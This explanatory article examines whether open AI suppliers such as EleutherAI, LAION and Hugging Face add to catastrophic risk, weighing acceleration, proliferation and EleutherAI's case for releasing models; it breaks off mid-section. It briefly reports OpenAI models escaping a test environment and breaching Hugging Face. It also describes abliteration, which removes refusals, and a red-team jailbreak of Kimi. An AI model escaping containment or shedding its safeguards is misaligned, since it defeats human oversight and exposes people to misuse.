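# Do suppliers of open AI datasets, libraries, models and hosting contribute to catastrophic risk?

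## Who supplies the open building blocks of AI, and what are they accused of?

Companies that build AI systems rarely make every part themselves. Some organisations collect text or images for training and give the collections away. Others write the software libraries that developers use to train and run models, publish finished models for anyone to download, or run the websites that store and distribute all of this. These organisations are suppliers, and anyone who uses what they provide to build or modify an AI system is a downstream developer. EleutherAI, LAION and Hugging Face are among the best-known suppliers.

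Critics accuse these suppliers of adding to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. The harm could come from misuse, where a model helps someone do deliberate damage, for instance with a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of control, where an AI system does damage that nobody ordered and its operators fail to stop it. A small loss of control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of the company's closed test environment and breached Hugging Face's production systems, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

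### One model, from raw text to user

The American company Together released the chatbot OpenChatKit in March 2023. It is weak by today's standards, but it is a good example because nearly every part of it came from somebody else and the origin of each part is public.

At the end of 2020 EleutherAI, then a group of volunteers, published the Pile, a collection of text that includes books, medical papers, program code, web pages and emails from employees at the bankrupt energy company Enron. Some of the web pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of the Pile at 1,346 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

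To turn text into a model, a developer needs a training library, which is ready-made code that splits the calculation over many processors and adjusts the model's parameters step by step. EleutherAI wrote one called GPT-NeoX, using PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks that began at Facebook, and code that Nvidia and Microsoft had published. With this library and computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, EleutherAI produced GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. The model has 20 billion parameters and, according to EleutherAI, was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. EleutherAI also wrote the Evaluation Harness, a program that runs a model through standard tests and scores the answers.

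GPT-NeoX-20B could continue a text but had not learned to hold a conversation. Together took its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and fine-tuned them, meaning it trained them further, on some 43 million instructions and dialogues from LAION. Together then put the new weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

The last step is running the model, which developers call inference. Much of the industry now does this with vLLM, a free library that serves a model to many users at once. Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after vLLM, writes that new models run on it from the day of their release. He has an interest in promoting vLLM, but his claim suggests how standard it has become. People who want a model on their own computer can use Ollama, which downloads and starts one with a single command. The company said in *all aboard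 open models* (2026) that 8.9 million developers used Ollama.

Most of this chain, including open datasets, training libraries and evaluation tools, works just as well for a developer that never publishes its weights. Dataset makers may therefore contribute to closed models without ever finding out.

### The suppliers today

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open replica of GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released that year. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff. Its recent releases include the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and Pythia, a set of models published with snapshots from throughout their training. Unusually for one of the accused suppliers, it also works on safeguards that survive when downloadable models are later fine-tuned.

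LAION is a German non-profit funded by donations and public grants. Its main product is LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Stability AI helped pay for the dataset and used it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download.

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, which the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, publishes more of its work than almost any other maker of language models. In November 2025 it released *Olmo 3* with what it calls the entire model flow, including the training data. Its position has since become less secure. Microsoft has hired Ai2's former chief executive and the researcher who led the Olmo models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, and the institute's main funder now prefers applied projects to open foundation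 models. Ai2 nonetheless released Olmicro on 30 November 2026, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with training snapshots, code and logs.

Hugging Face is a company that mainly runs a hosting platform, which stores and distributes what other people upload. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users, as reported in The Tribune's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.93 billion*. Hugging Face also writes software, including Safetensors, a file format for storing weights safely. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

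Safetensors now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, as does Helion, another programming tool. It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors* describes the foundation as a neutral home within the Linux Foundation. Besides PyTorch and vLLM, the PyTorch Foundation hosts DeepSpeed, which makes training more efficient, and Ray, which spreads work over many machines. Many companies depend on these libraries, which no single company owns.

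Other suppliers are companies that publish model weights, led by Chinese firms such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American group is smaller, and Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes much of it as Nvidia and start-ups it has invested in. One young American firm, Arcee AI, risked much of its remaining cash on a single 33-day training run. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish the weights of some models. These companies aim to make money, and Nvidia sells the processors on which most models run, so their reasons for openness may differ from those of a 15-person institute.

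### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with its training code and its data, or at least enough information to rebuild the data. Olmo 3 is open-source, but most of the well-known downloadable models are only open-weight. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company F5 Labs, who point out that outsiders don't know what most of the Chinese models were trained on.

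Solaiman and colleagues note that the field has never agreed on what "open source" means. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, for example, applies the term to any model whose source code is public, and so counts Moonshot's Kimi as both open source and open-weight.

The distinction matters for judging suppliers because releasing weights gives away a finished capability, while releasing data and training code gives away something closer to a recipe. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model at once, and can also retrain it, but learns only a limited amount about how to build a better one. Data and training code are of little use to someone who wants a chatbot right away, but of considerable use to a laboratory planning its next model.

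Outsiders also cannot establish which open datasets went into a closed model, or into an open-weight model whose developer does not disclose its training data. A dataset maker's contribution is easiest to prove in the most open models, which are seldom the most capable.

### Two ways to add to the risk

"Contributing to catastrophic risk" can mean two things that have little to do with each other.

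Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, reach some capability. A dataset can do this. Solaiman and colleagues write that the Pile contributed to many later datasets and models, including LLaMA, the language model that Meta introduced in February 2023. Meta did not have to collect that portion of its training text from scratch. If this saved time, LLaMA arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, and so perhaps did whatever others learned from it. The amount of time saved is very uncertain, since a contribution to a model may save a year or an afternoon, but there is little dispute that the effect is to speed up development. Solaiman and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face and EleutherAI, list this reuse of the Pile among the benefits of accessible data, while critics count it as a drawback.

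Proliferation means giving more people access to an existing capability, whether or not the frontier advances. The clearest example here is Hugging Face's hosting of "abliterated" models. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and abliteration alters the weights so that the model no longer refuses anything. Hugging Face listed about 600 such models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News later found more than 8,000 by searching for the word "abliterated". Hugging Face made these models easy to find and download without having to train them or remove their refusals itself.

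Those counts are of listings, and a listing may be a tiny model, a near-copy of another listing, or a file that hardly anyone has downloaded. Removing the refusals has also become easy enough to do at home. WXXI News describes a free tool, Heretic, that needs two lines of instructions and sometimes only a few minutes. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, acknowledges that most recorded criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, although RUSI expects trouble from open ones. The listings show that a capability has spread, but they don't measure how much harm has followed.

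Proliferation mainly raises the risk of misuse, and acceleration mainly raises the risk of losing control, but each can contribute to both. Every additional person with an unguarded model is one more who might misuse it, and a model that many people run could escape the control of any of them. Faster progress at the frontier leaves less time to work out how to keep control of AI systems, and it also brings forward the day when a model could help with a weapon. In a week-long test, Mindgard, a company that helps others defend their AI systems, persuaded Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and the model then wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher wrote on the company's blog that such an agent could in theory create many others, according to CBS News. Nobody has shown this happening, but Moonshot would have no way to notice it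 on somebody else's computer.

A supplier can be guilty of only one of the two charges. The Pile is a dataset and cannot answer a question about explosives, so on its own it gives a terrorist nothing, however much it helped Meta. Storing copies of last year's models does little to advance the frontier, even if the platform reaches many people. Publishing the weights of a strong enough model could support both charges, because amateurs can run it and rival laboratories can study it.

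### The case against the suppliers, and their reply

The public debate in 2026 has mostly been about open weights. Critics object first that a release is permanent. Nobody can revoke or update weights that are already on other people's machines, whereas a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults. Axios attributes this argument to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its own models closed. According to Willison (2026), Amodei worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having stronger AI than the United States. He does not want a ban, and in a July 2026 statement Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Others extend the criticism beyond the companies that train models. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study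 from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments could contribute to an attack. Suppliers of datasets and libraries are accused of speeding up AI development. Public data and code let every laboratory build on the others' work, so dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

The suppliers reply that closing these resources would do more harm than good. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies made this case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on its website. They traced their position to the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who disputed that software could advance only under tight company control. NVIDIA's copy of the letter lists Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the first signatories. The signatories concede that open weights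 carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, for example, the guardrails of leading closed models misclassified its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attack and blocked them, so it used open-weight models to help instead. EleutherAI argues that independent researchers must be able to study powerful models, and that the employees of a few companies should not decide the technology's future alone. The creator of the widely used database Redis, who writes as antirez, agrees that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, during the testing of a model that nobody outside can download.

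## How much have open datasets and libraries contributed to frontier models?

A dataset or library can only have brought dangerous capabilities forward if frontier developers used it and would have been slower without it. Developers often name what they used, so use is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to establish that they would have been slower, because that depends on what else they could have used, how long a replacement would have taken to make, and whether they already had one. A list of famous companies that trained on the Pile is evidence of use, but the list could be long even if none of them needed the Pile.

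### The Pile

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of text (about 886 gigabytes) from 22 sources. Solaiman and colleagues' larger figure of 1,346 gigabytes includes repeats, because EleutherAI intended a model to train on some sources more than once, such as Wikipedia three times and medical papers twice. With these repeats, filtered web pages from Common Crawl make up 18% of the Pile, medical papers 14%, a collection of pirated books known as Books3 12%, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to 10%. The rest includes program code, court opinions and film subtitles.

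EleutherAI's own contribution was to choose, extract and clean the data. It introduced 14 new datasets for the project and used others, including Books3 and Wikipedia, almost unchanged. To test the mixture, it trained models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, some on the Pile and others on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile-trained models were better at predicting every kind of text in the Pile, as one would expect, but they also did better on outside tests.

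In July 2024, Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* reported that several large companies had trained AI on the Pile. Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Databricks describe doing so in research papers and posts, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had used it for its assistant Claude. Of the six, only Anthropic now competes to build the world's most capable model, and its published statement does not specify which versions of Claude were trained on the Pile or how much of their training text came from it. The reporters could not compile a full list of the Pile's users.

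Meta's LLaMA is the best-documented case. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give the whole mixture:

| Training text | Share | Where Meta got it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | Five public crawls, which Meta filtered itself |
| C4 | 15% | Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl |
| GitHub code | 4.5% | A public collection on Google BigQuery |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | Wikipedia's public copies |
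| Books | 4.5% | Project Gutenberg, and Books3 from the Pile |
| arXiv papers | 2.5% | Source files from arXiv |
| Stack Exchange answers | 2% | Stack Exchange's public copy |

Meta took only Books3 from the Pile, so the Pile's share of LLaMA's training text was below 4.5%. The Pile also included code, Wikipedia, arXiv papers and Stack Exchange answers, but Meta prepared its own versions of all four. A programmer named Shawn Presser had put Books3 online before EleutherAI added it to the Pile, so EleutherAI is only partly responsible for it.

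*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimated a training mixture for LLaMA very different from the one Meta reported. It based the estimate on the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. A tokenizer learns frequent pieces first, so their order is evidence of what kind of text it learned from. But a developer can build the tokenizer from one sample of text and train the model on another, so Meta's percentages may still be right.

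Companies willing to take legal risks had little trouble replacing Books3, as a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic showed. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, which contains 196,640 books, in January or February 2021. That June he downloaded at least 25 times as many, over five million, from Library Genesis, another pirate library. He could presumably have gone there first. Anthropic later bought and scanned printed books too, as Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025) recounts. The same court's *Order on Class Certification* adds that Mann hoped the pirated books might be useful for training language models "or for something else", which suggests that Anthropic was not waiting for one crucial dataset.

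Google and its subsidiary DeepMind already had plenty of books. Their models PaLM and Chinchilla outperformed LLaMA on a broad test of knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suggest this may be because LLaMA was trained on 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while those models were trained on up to two terabytes of books.

The Pile as a whole was also replaceable. When it appeared, the obvious alternative was C4, which Google and DeepMind used for T5, LaMDA and Gopher, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). *RedPajama* (2024) later rebuilt LLaMA's corpus from public sources and removed Books3 over copyright. *Dolma* (2024) offers three trillion tokens (pieces of words), about twice what LLaMA used. Both came years after the Pile, and their makers could learn from it, so they don't prove that somebody else would have done the same work in 2020. EleutherAI has since replaced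 the Pile with the eight-terabyte Common Pile, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), though copies of the original still circulate on file-sharing services.

The Pile probably saved a company like Meta or Anthropic some weeks or months of work on one part of its training text. It probably saved volunteers, universities and small firms much more, because they had no text collection as large as Google's.

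LLaMA relied far more on Common Crawl, which supplied 82% of its training text if we include C4. Gao and colleagues observe that by 2020 most large language models relied on Common Crawl for most or all of their data. Developers do seem to have depended on it, at least in those years. A rich company can run its own crawler, as Anthropic now does, but a new crawler cannot collect pages that have already disappeared.

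### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION-5B contributed more directly to a famous model, Stable Diffusion. LAION collected image links and captions from Common Crawl and used OpenAI's published CLIP model to remove pairs whose captions didn't match the images. Researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway, using computing power from Stability AI, then trained Stable Diffusion on roughly two billion of the pairs with English captions, and then on smaller selections of sharp and attractive images. The weights became public in August 2022.

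Stable Diffusion would very likely have come later without LAION-5B, because no other public collection of captioned images was close to it in size. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls LAION "critical" for open data in computer vision.

The leading laboratories depended less on LAION. OpenAI presented its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, using its own collection of pictures. Google presented Imagen a month later and reported training it on about 400 million pairs from an earlier LAION dataset and about 460 million from internal collections. With that many pairs of its own, Google could have built something similar without LAION. LAION's main effect was to make a capability that two companies already had available to everyone, rather than to speed up its development.

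### The libraries

PyTorch is the strongest candidate for an open dataset or library that frontier laboratories depend on. OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it would standardise on PyTorch. Meta trained LLaMA with it, although Touvron and colleagues wrote one step of the training calculation by hand because PyTorch's automatic version repeated too much work.

Google has its own toolkits, TensorFlow and JAX, so a frontier laboratory can do without PyTorch. A laboratory can also switch from one toolkit to another. EleutherAI wrote the training code for its GPT-Neo models with a Google TensorFlow library and released GPT-NeoX in PyTorch the same year, according to the list of software in *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). EleutherAI's volunteers had a small code base, and OpenAI would need far longer to switch today. But if Facebook had kept PyTorch to itself, OpenAI would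 probably have stayed with TensorFlow and lost some convenience. The most important open library came from one of the world's largest technology companies, which is awkward for critics of small non-profits.

Hugging Face's Transformers lets people load, run and fine-tune many kinds of published model with the same few commands. Researchers, start-ups and hobbyists use it constantly. Meta, however, used its own code to train the largest LLaMA model, which took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. Other frontier laboratories say little about their training software, but they have strong reasons to write code for their own machines, and Hugging Face did not design Transformers for runs of that size. Without Transformers, people would have had to work with each developer's separate code, which would have slowed the spread of models more than progress at the frontier.

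Tan and colleagues report that American national laboratories use EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX library, but a company could also directly use the Nvidia and Microsoft code that GPT-NeoX is built on.

vLLM first came out in June 2023. ChatGPT had already been public for half a year, so OpenAI must have had serving software of its own. vLLM matters most to companies that run open-weight models, and they could turn to SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, probably at some cost in speed or convenience.

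The Evaluation Harness is the clearest example of a tool that laboratories use without depending on it much. Touvron and colleagues score multiple-choice questions with a method from a 2021 work by Gao and others, apparently the Harness. The method adjusts the probability that the model gives each answer for the answer's length in characters, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues, who belonged to EleutherAI, wrote in 2022 that many language-modelling groups commonly used both the Harness and the Pile. A large laboratory could write such tests itself in a few weeks, but sharing them makes everyone's scores comparable.

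### What the laboratories disclose now

Most of this detail concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Since January 2026 a Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compared the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither names any datasets. Both give only broad categories, such as publicly available information and data from partners.

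Anthropic's *Model training notice* mentions its own web crawler and third-party datasets, some bought and some that the third parties have "made openly available". So Anthropic apparently still uses open datasets, but nobody outside the company knows which ones or whether they matter. OpenAI describes its collection methods in less detail, according to PYMNTS. AB 2013 covers data, so the companies do not have to list the libraries they use.

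Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pay billions of dollars for data, including simulated tasks on which models practise. This suggests that free text from the web is not enough. Tan and colleagues nonetheless argue that volunteers' datasets, tests and tools often benefit the companies that train closed models. This is plausible, but they do not measure the benefit.

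### Can anyone measure a supplier's share of progress?

Several research groups have tried to work out where AI progress comes from. They usually start with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, its efficiency gain is tenfold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared how older and newer designs improve as they grow. They estimate that the methods of 2023 were about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, would have been at that year's scale of training.

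Two changes explain most of the gain. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues included contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total.

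Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, three years before EleutherAI existed, and DeepMind published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022. EleutherAI's clearest technical influence on LLaMA was much smaller than either of these. Touvron and colleagues credit "GPTNeo", evidently EleutherAI's series of models, as their inspiration for using rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position in a text. Other researchers had invented the technique, and EleutherAI adopted and promoted it early. Gundlach and colleagues found only small gains from changing how a model encodes position.

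These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the test models had at most 29 million parameters and the large factors come from extending a trend far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute the gains to ideas rather than organisations, and they ran no experiments on datasets, where open suppliers might have contributed most.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. At first sight, this is strong evidence that dataset makers are important.

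But the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, the much smaller 2019 collection used as the starting point. Patel and his co-author think that training on patents and program code did little to raise scores on their test, which consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger training runs. Their largest runs used about 1/50,000 of the compute used to train the largest LLaMA. They also warn that careful selection of data may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They tested public datasets, and a closed laboratory may have made the same improvements privately.

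A larger comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older public web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to the worst of those datasets could match one using the best in about nine months by using more compute. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that losing any one of the datasets would have delayed a rich laboratory by months rather than years.

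Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead analysed 809 finished models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated statistically how much of the differences in the models' test scores came from compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own skill, and features particular to each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, shared methods and developers' own techniques mattered much more, so open suppliers may have helped trailing developers more than leading ones.

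The factor of 7.5 includes the effects of papers from Google and anything else that spread through the field, such as employees changing jobs, as well as the open suppliers' contribution. That contribution could still be larger than 7.5, because the factor misses some effects of libraries. If a library helps a company use 10,000 processors at once, the benefit is counted under compute. If every developer used a library throughout the period, its benefit isn't counted at all, because a statistical comparison of models cannot detect something they all have in common.

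Researchers don't even agree on the total gain in training efficiency to be divided among contributors. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Download counts are more precise, but they measure file transfers rather than contributions to frontier models. Tan and colleagues report that in late May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had six million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, EleutherAI's Pythia 900,000, and a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from Ai2 only 29,000. One program that fetches a model every night can add dozens of downloads a month, and some of Pythia's come from researchers who use it to study how models learn. A frontier laboratory could download a dataset once and build its next model on it, adding only one download to the count.

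Counts of derivative models, which are made by modifying another model's weights, are useful for following proliferation, but they also leave out closed models and the influence of datasets and libraries. For example, OpenChatKit counts as a derivative of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, but LLaMA doesn't count as a derivative of anything from EleutherAI, even though it was trained on Books3 and uses rotary embeddings.

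The table shows how much the evidence establishes about each resource's contribution. The last column is a judgement about the leading laboratories only, because smaller developers had fewer alternatives.

| Supply | Documented frontier use | Nearest substitute | Confidence that leading laboratories could have managed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Anthropic for Claude; Meta took Books3 for LLaMA | C4, other book collections, a company's own crawls | Fairly high, though Anthropic has not said how much it used |
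| Common Crawl | 82% of LLaMA's training text, including C4 | A company's own crawler | Low for the years around 2020, higher now |
| LAION-5B | No clear case; Google used an earlier LAION dataset for Imagen | Private image collections | High |
| PyTorch | OpenAI and Meta | TensorFlow or JAX | Medium: alternatives existed, but switching now would be slow |
| Transformers | No clear case in frontier training | A laboratory's own code | Fairly high, though laboratories disclose little |
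| vLLM | No clear case among closed models | In-house software, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | High for closed models, medium for open-weight ones |
| Evaluation Harness | Meta apparently used its scoring method for LLaMA | In-house tests | High |

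## Why did EleutherAI release its models, and was it right?

EleutherAI is the hardest supplier to dismiss as careless. Its founders believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they debated whether publishing a large language model would make one more likely before they released several models. They recorded their reasons at the time, so we can check them against what happened next.

When EleutherAI formed, OpenAI let only selected researchers use GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest open model of the same kind had 1.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion) in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. It had hoped to build a model as large as GPT-3. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, CoreWeave agreed to provide the processors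 in return for prominent public thanks, a compressed version of the model and the public release of its weights. The deal led to GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of the planned size.

EleutherAI gave its reasons for releasing its models in a short 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It claimed that some important safety research is impossible without a large model's weights, that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI's paper about it, and that keeping models private does not protect public debate from manipulation.

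### Did safety researchers need the weights?

EleutherAI thought the first AI able to transform the world might be a much larger version of existing models, with no radically new design. If so, researchers could learn about dangerous future models by studying current, harmless ones. GPT-3 had caused no disaster, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world, and that there was still time to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, need the weights themselves. Some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, also become noticeable only in larger models.

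The forecast has held up well. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures how badly the company's models predict the next piece of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Now that the score has dropped below 0.8, OpenAI reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. Its models still start out as predictors of text, as GPT-J did, though OpenAI then adds other kinds of training.

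Researchers used EleutherAI's models. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, cite seven works that earlier public releases had made possible. Not all seven can have depended on EleutherAI's models, since one dates from 2020, before the group had released any, and another is about datasets of images and captions. But some of the others would have been very hard with a closed model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models and GPT-J the beginnings of passages from their training text, checked whether the models continued them word for word, and found that larger models had memorised more. In another study, which Black and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper, GPT-J did better on sums that appeared often in the Pile, which suggests that some of its arithmetic relied on familiarity rather than calculation. Both studies needed the training data as well as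 the weights, and OpenAI had published neither for GPT-3.

Pythia, released in 2023, is better suited to this kind of work than any of the earlier models. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can use the training snapshots to see when an ability appears and what text the model had been trained on by then. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used two small Pythia models to test sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often understand. Anthropic developed the same method independently that year on a small model of its own.

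These examples support open models more than they support *large* open models. The smallest Pythia model is 2,500 times smaller than GPT-3. A well-known study from David Bau's laboratory found where a model stores a fact and edited the weights to change it. The study used GPT-J, but also GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, later recalled that alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) had told him to just use GPT-2 and asked him to name three experiments that needed something bigger. He replied that he could have named three, but that most of what he knew came from building large models and staring at them. That is a good reason to build a large model, but not a reason to publish it.

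At best, EleutherAI's members hoped their models would lead to an alignment technique that would still work on AI more capable than people. No one has yet developed such a technique, with EleutherAI's models or any others. The releases did lead to useful but modest research. Hundreds of researchers carried it out, according to *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum by Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director.

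Black and colleagues concede that the release carries "negative risks due to the potential acceleration of capabilities research", but judge that the benefits outweigh them. They name papers to support the benefits but give no estimate of the risks. Their test results suggest that the acceleration from the weights alone was small. Meta had already released a 13-billion-parameter model, and GPT-NeoX-20B beat it on 22 of 32 tests, lost on four and roughly tied on six. Some companies by then had models with over 500 billion parameters and had little to learn from one with 20 billion.

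EleutherAI's members have argued that their models were too far behind the frontier to speed it up much. That is in tension with Biderman's statement to the senators that open-source researchers had always been AI's "core innovation engine". She was asking for public funding, and she meant open research in general, including work by large companies. But if open research drives progress, open researchers have to accept some responsibility for acceleration.

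EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. That number was a poor example, because models almost certainly became useful for serious hacking well below it. It is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B and about a thousand times the size of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling was the largest American open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

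A limit based on what a model can do would have been more useful, though a model's abilities are hard to judge in advance. For example, in July 2021 OpenAI released some image models on the grounds that they could draw only a fixed list of categories. Six days later, as EleutherAI proudly recalled, one of its members, RiversHaveWings, had found a way to make them draw from written descriptions.

### Was the damage already done?

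EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. The paper showed that a company could get GPT-3's abilities by making a familiar design much bigger. Leahy liked to say, borrowing a line about the atomic bomb, that the only secret was that it was possible. By 2021 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and groups in China and South Korea had announced large models of their own. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers could build such a model in their free time on donated computers, just about anyone could.

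EleutherAI gave no calculation for the 99%. But Ben Cottier's later report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how models like GPT-3 spread, and its findings support about half of the argument. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind and Google did not need EleutherAI's help, because they already had the engineers, data and processors, and mainly lacked the conviction that such a large model was worth building.

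Everyone else found it much harder. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 on purpose was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months. Cottier was 85% confident that in those two years no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model on its own. The only other deliberate attempt he knew of, by the EleutherAI volunteers who were supposed to prove that anyone could do it, had failed.

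The main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing to develop GPT-3, including trial and error, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's training data would have cost only about $660,000, so a free dataset like the Pile removed one of the smaller costs. Open training tools mattered more. Rethink Priorities ranks them third among the things that helped others catch up, behind publicity about GPT-3 and donated computing.

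Not all of the publicity came from the paper, either. Excitement about GPT-3 surged only after people with access to OpenAI's service began posting demonstrations on Twitter, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022). Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months, but he could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the excitement or of inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3, which then "did add an organizational push". So "99% at the moment of publication" is far too precise, although OpenAI, not EleutherAI, still caused most of the remaining damage.

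The argument is therefore a good defence against the charge of acceleration but a weak one against proliferation. For nearly two years after the paper, people outside a few rich organisations could not run anything as good as GPT-3 on their own machines, and EleutherAI's whole purpose was to change that.

EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Black and colleagues add that the governments and companies able to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". But publishing weights gives them to everybody, so the person to worry about is the worst one who downloads them. If damage is as concentrated as EleutherAI believed, that person matters a great deal, and may not be rich. For example, a small group planning a biological attack could have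 the will and lack only the expertise.

This hardly mattered in 2021, because GPT-J was too weak to supply the expertise. It matters for stronger models, so anyone who reuses EleutherAI's argument to justify an open-weight release in 2026 should first check what the model can do.

### Does withholding a model protect public debate?

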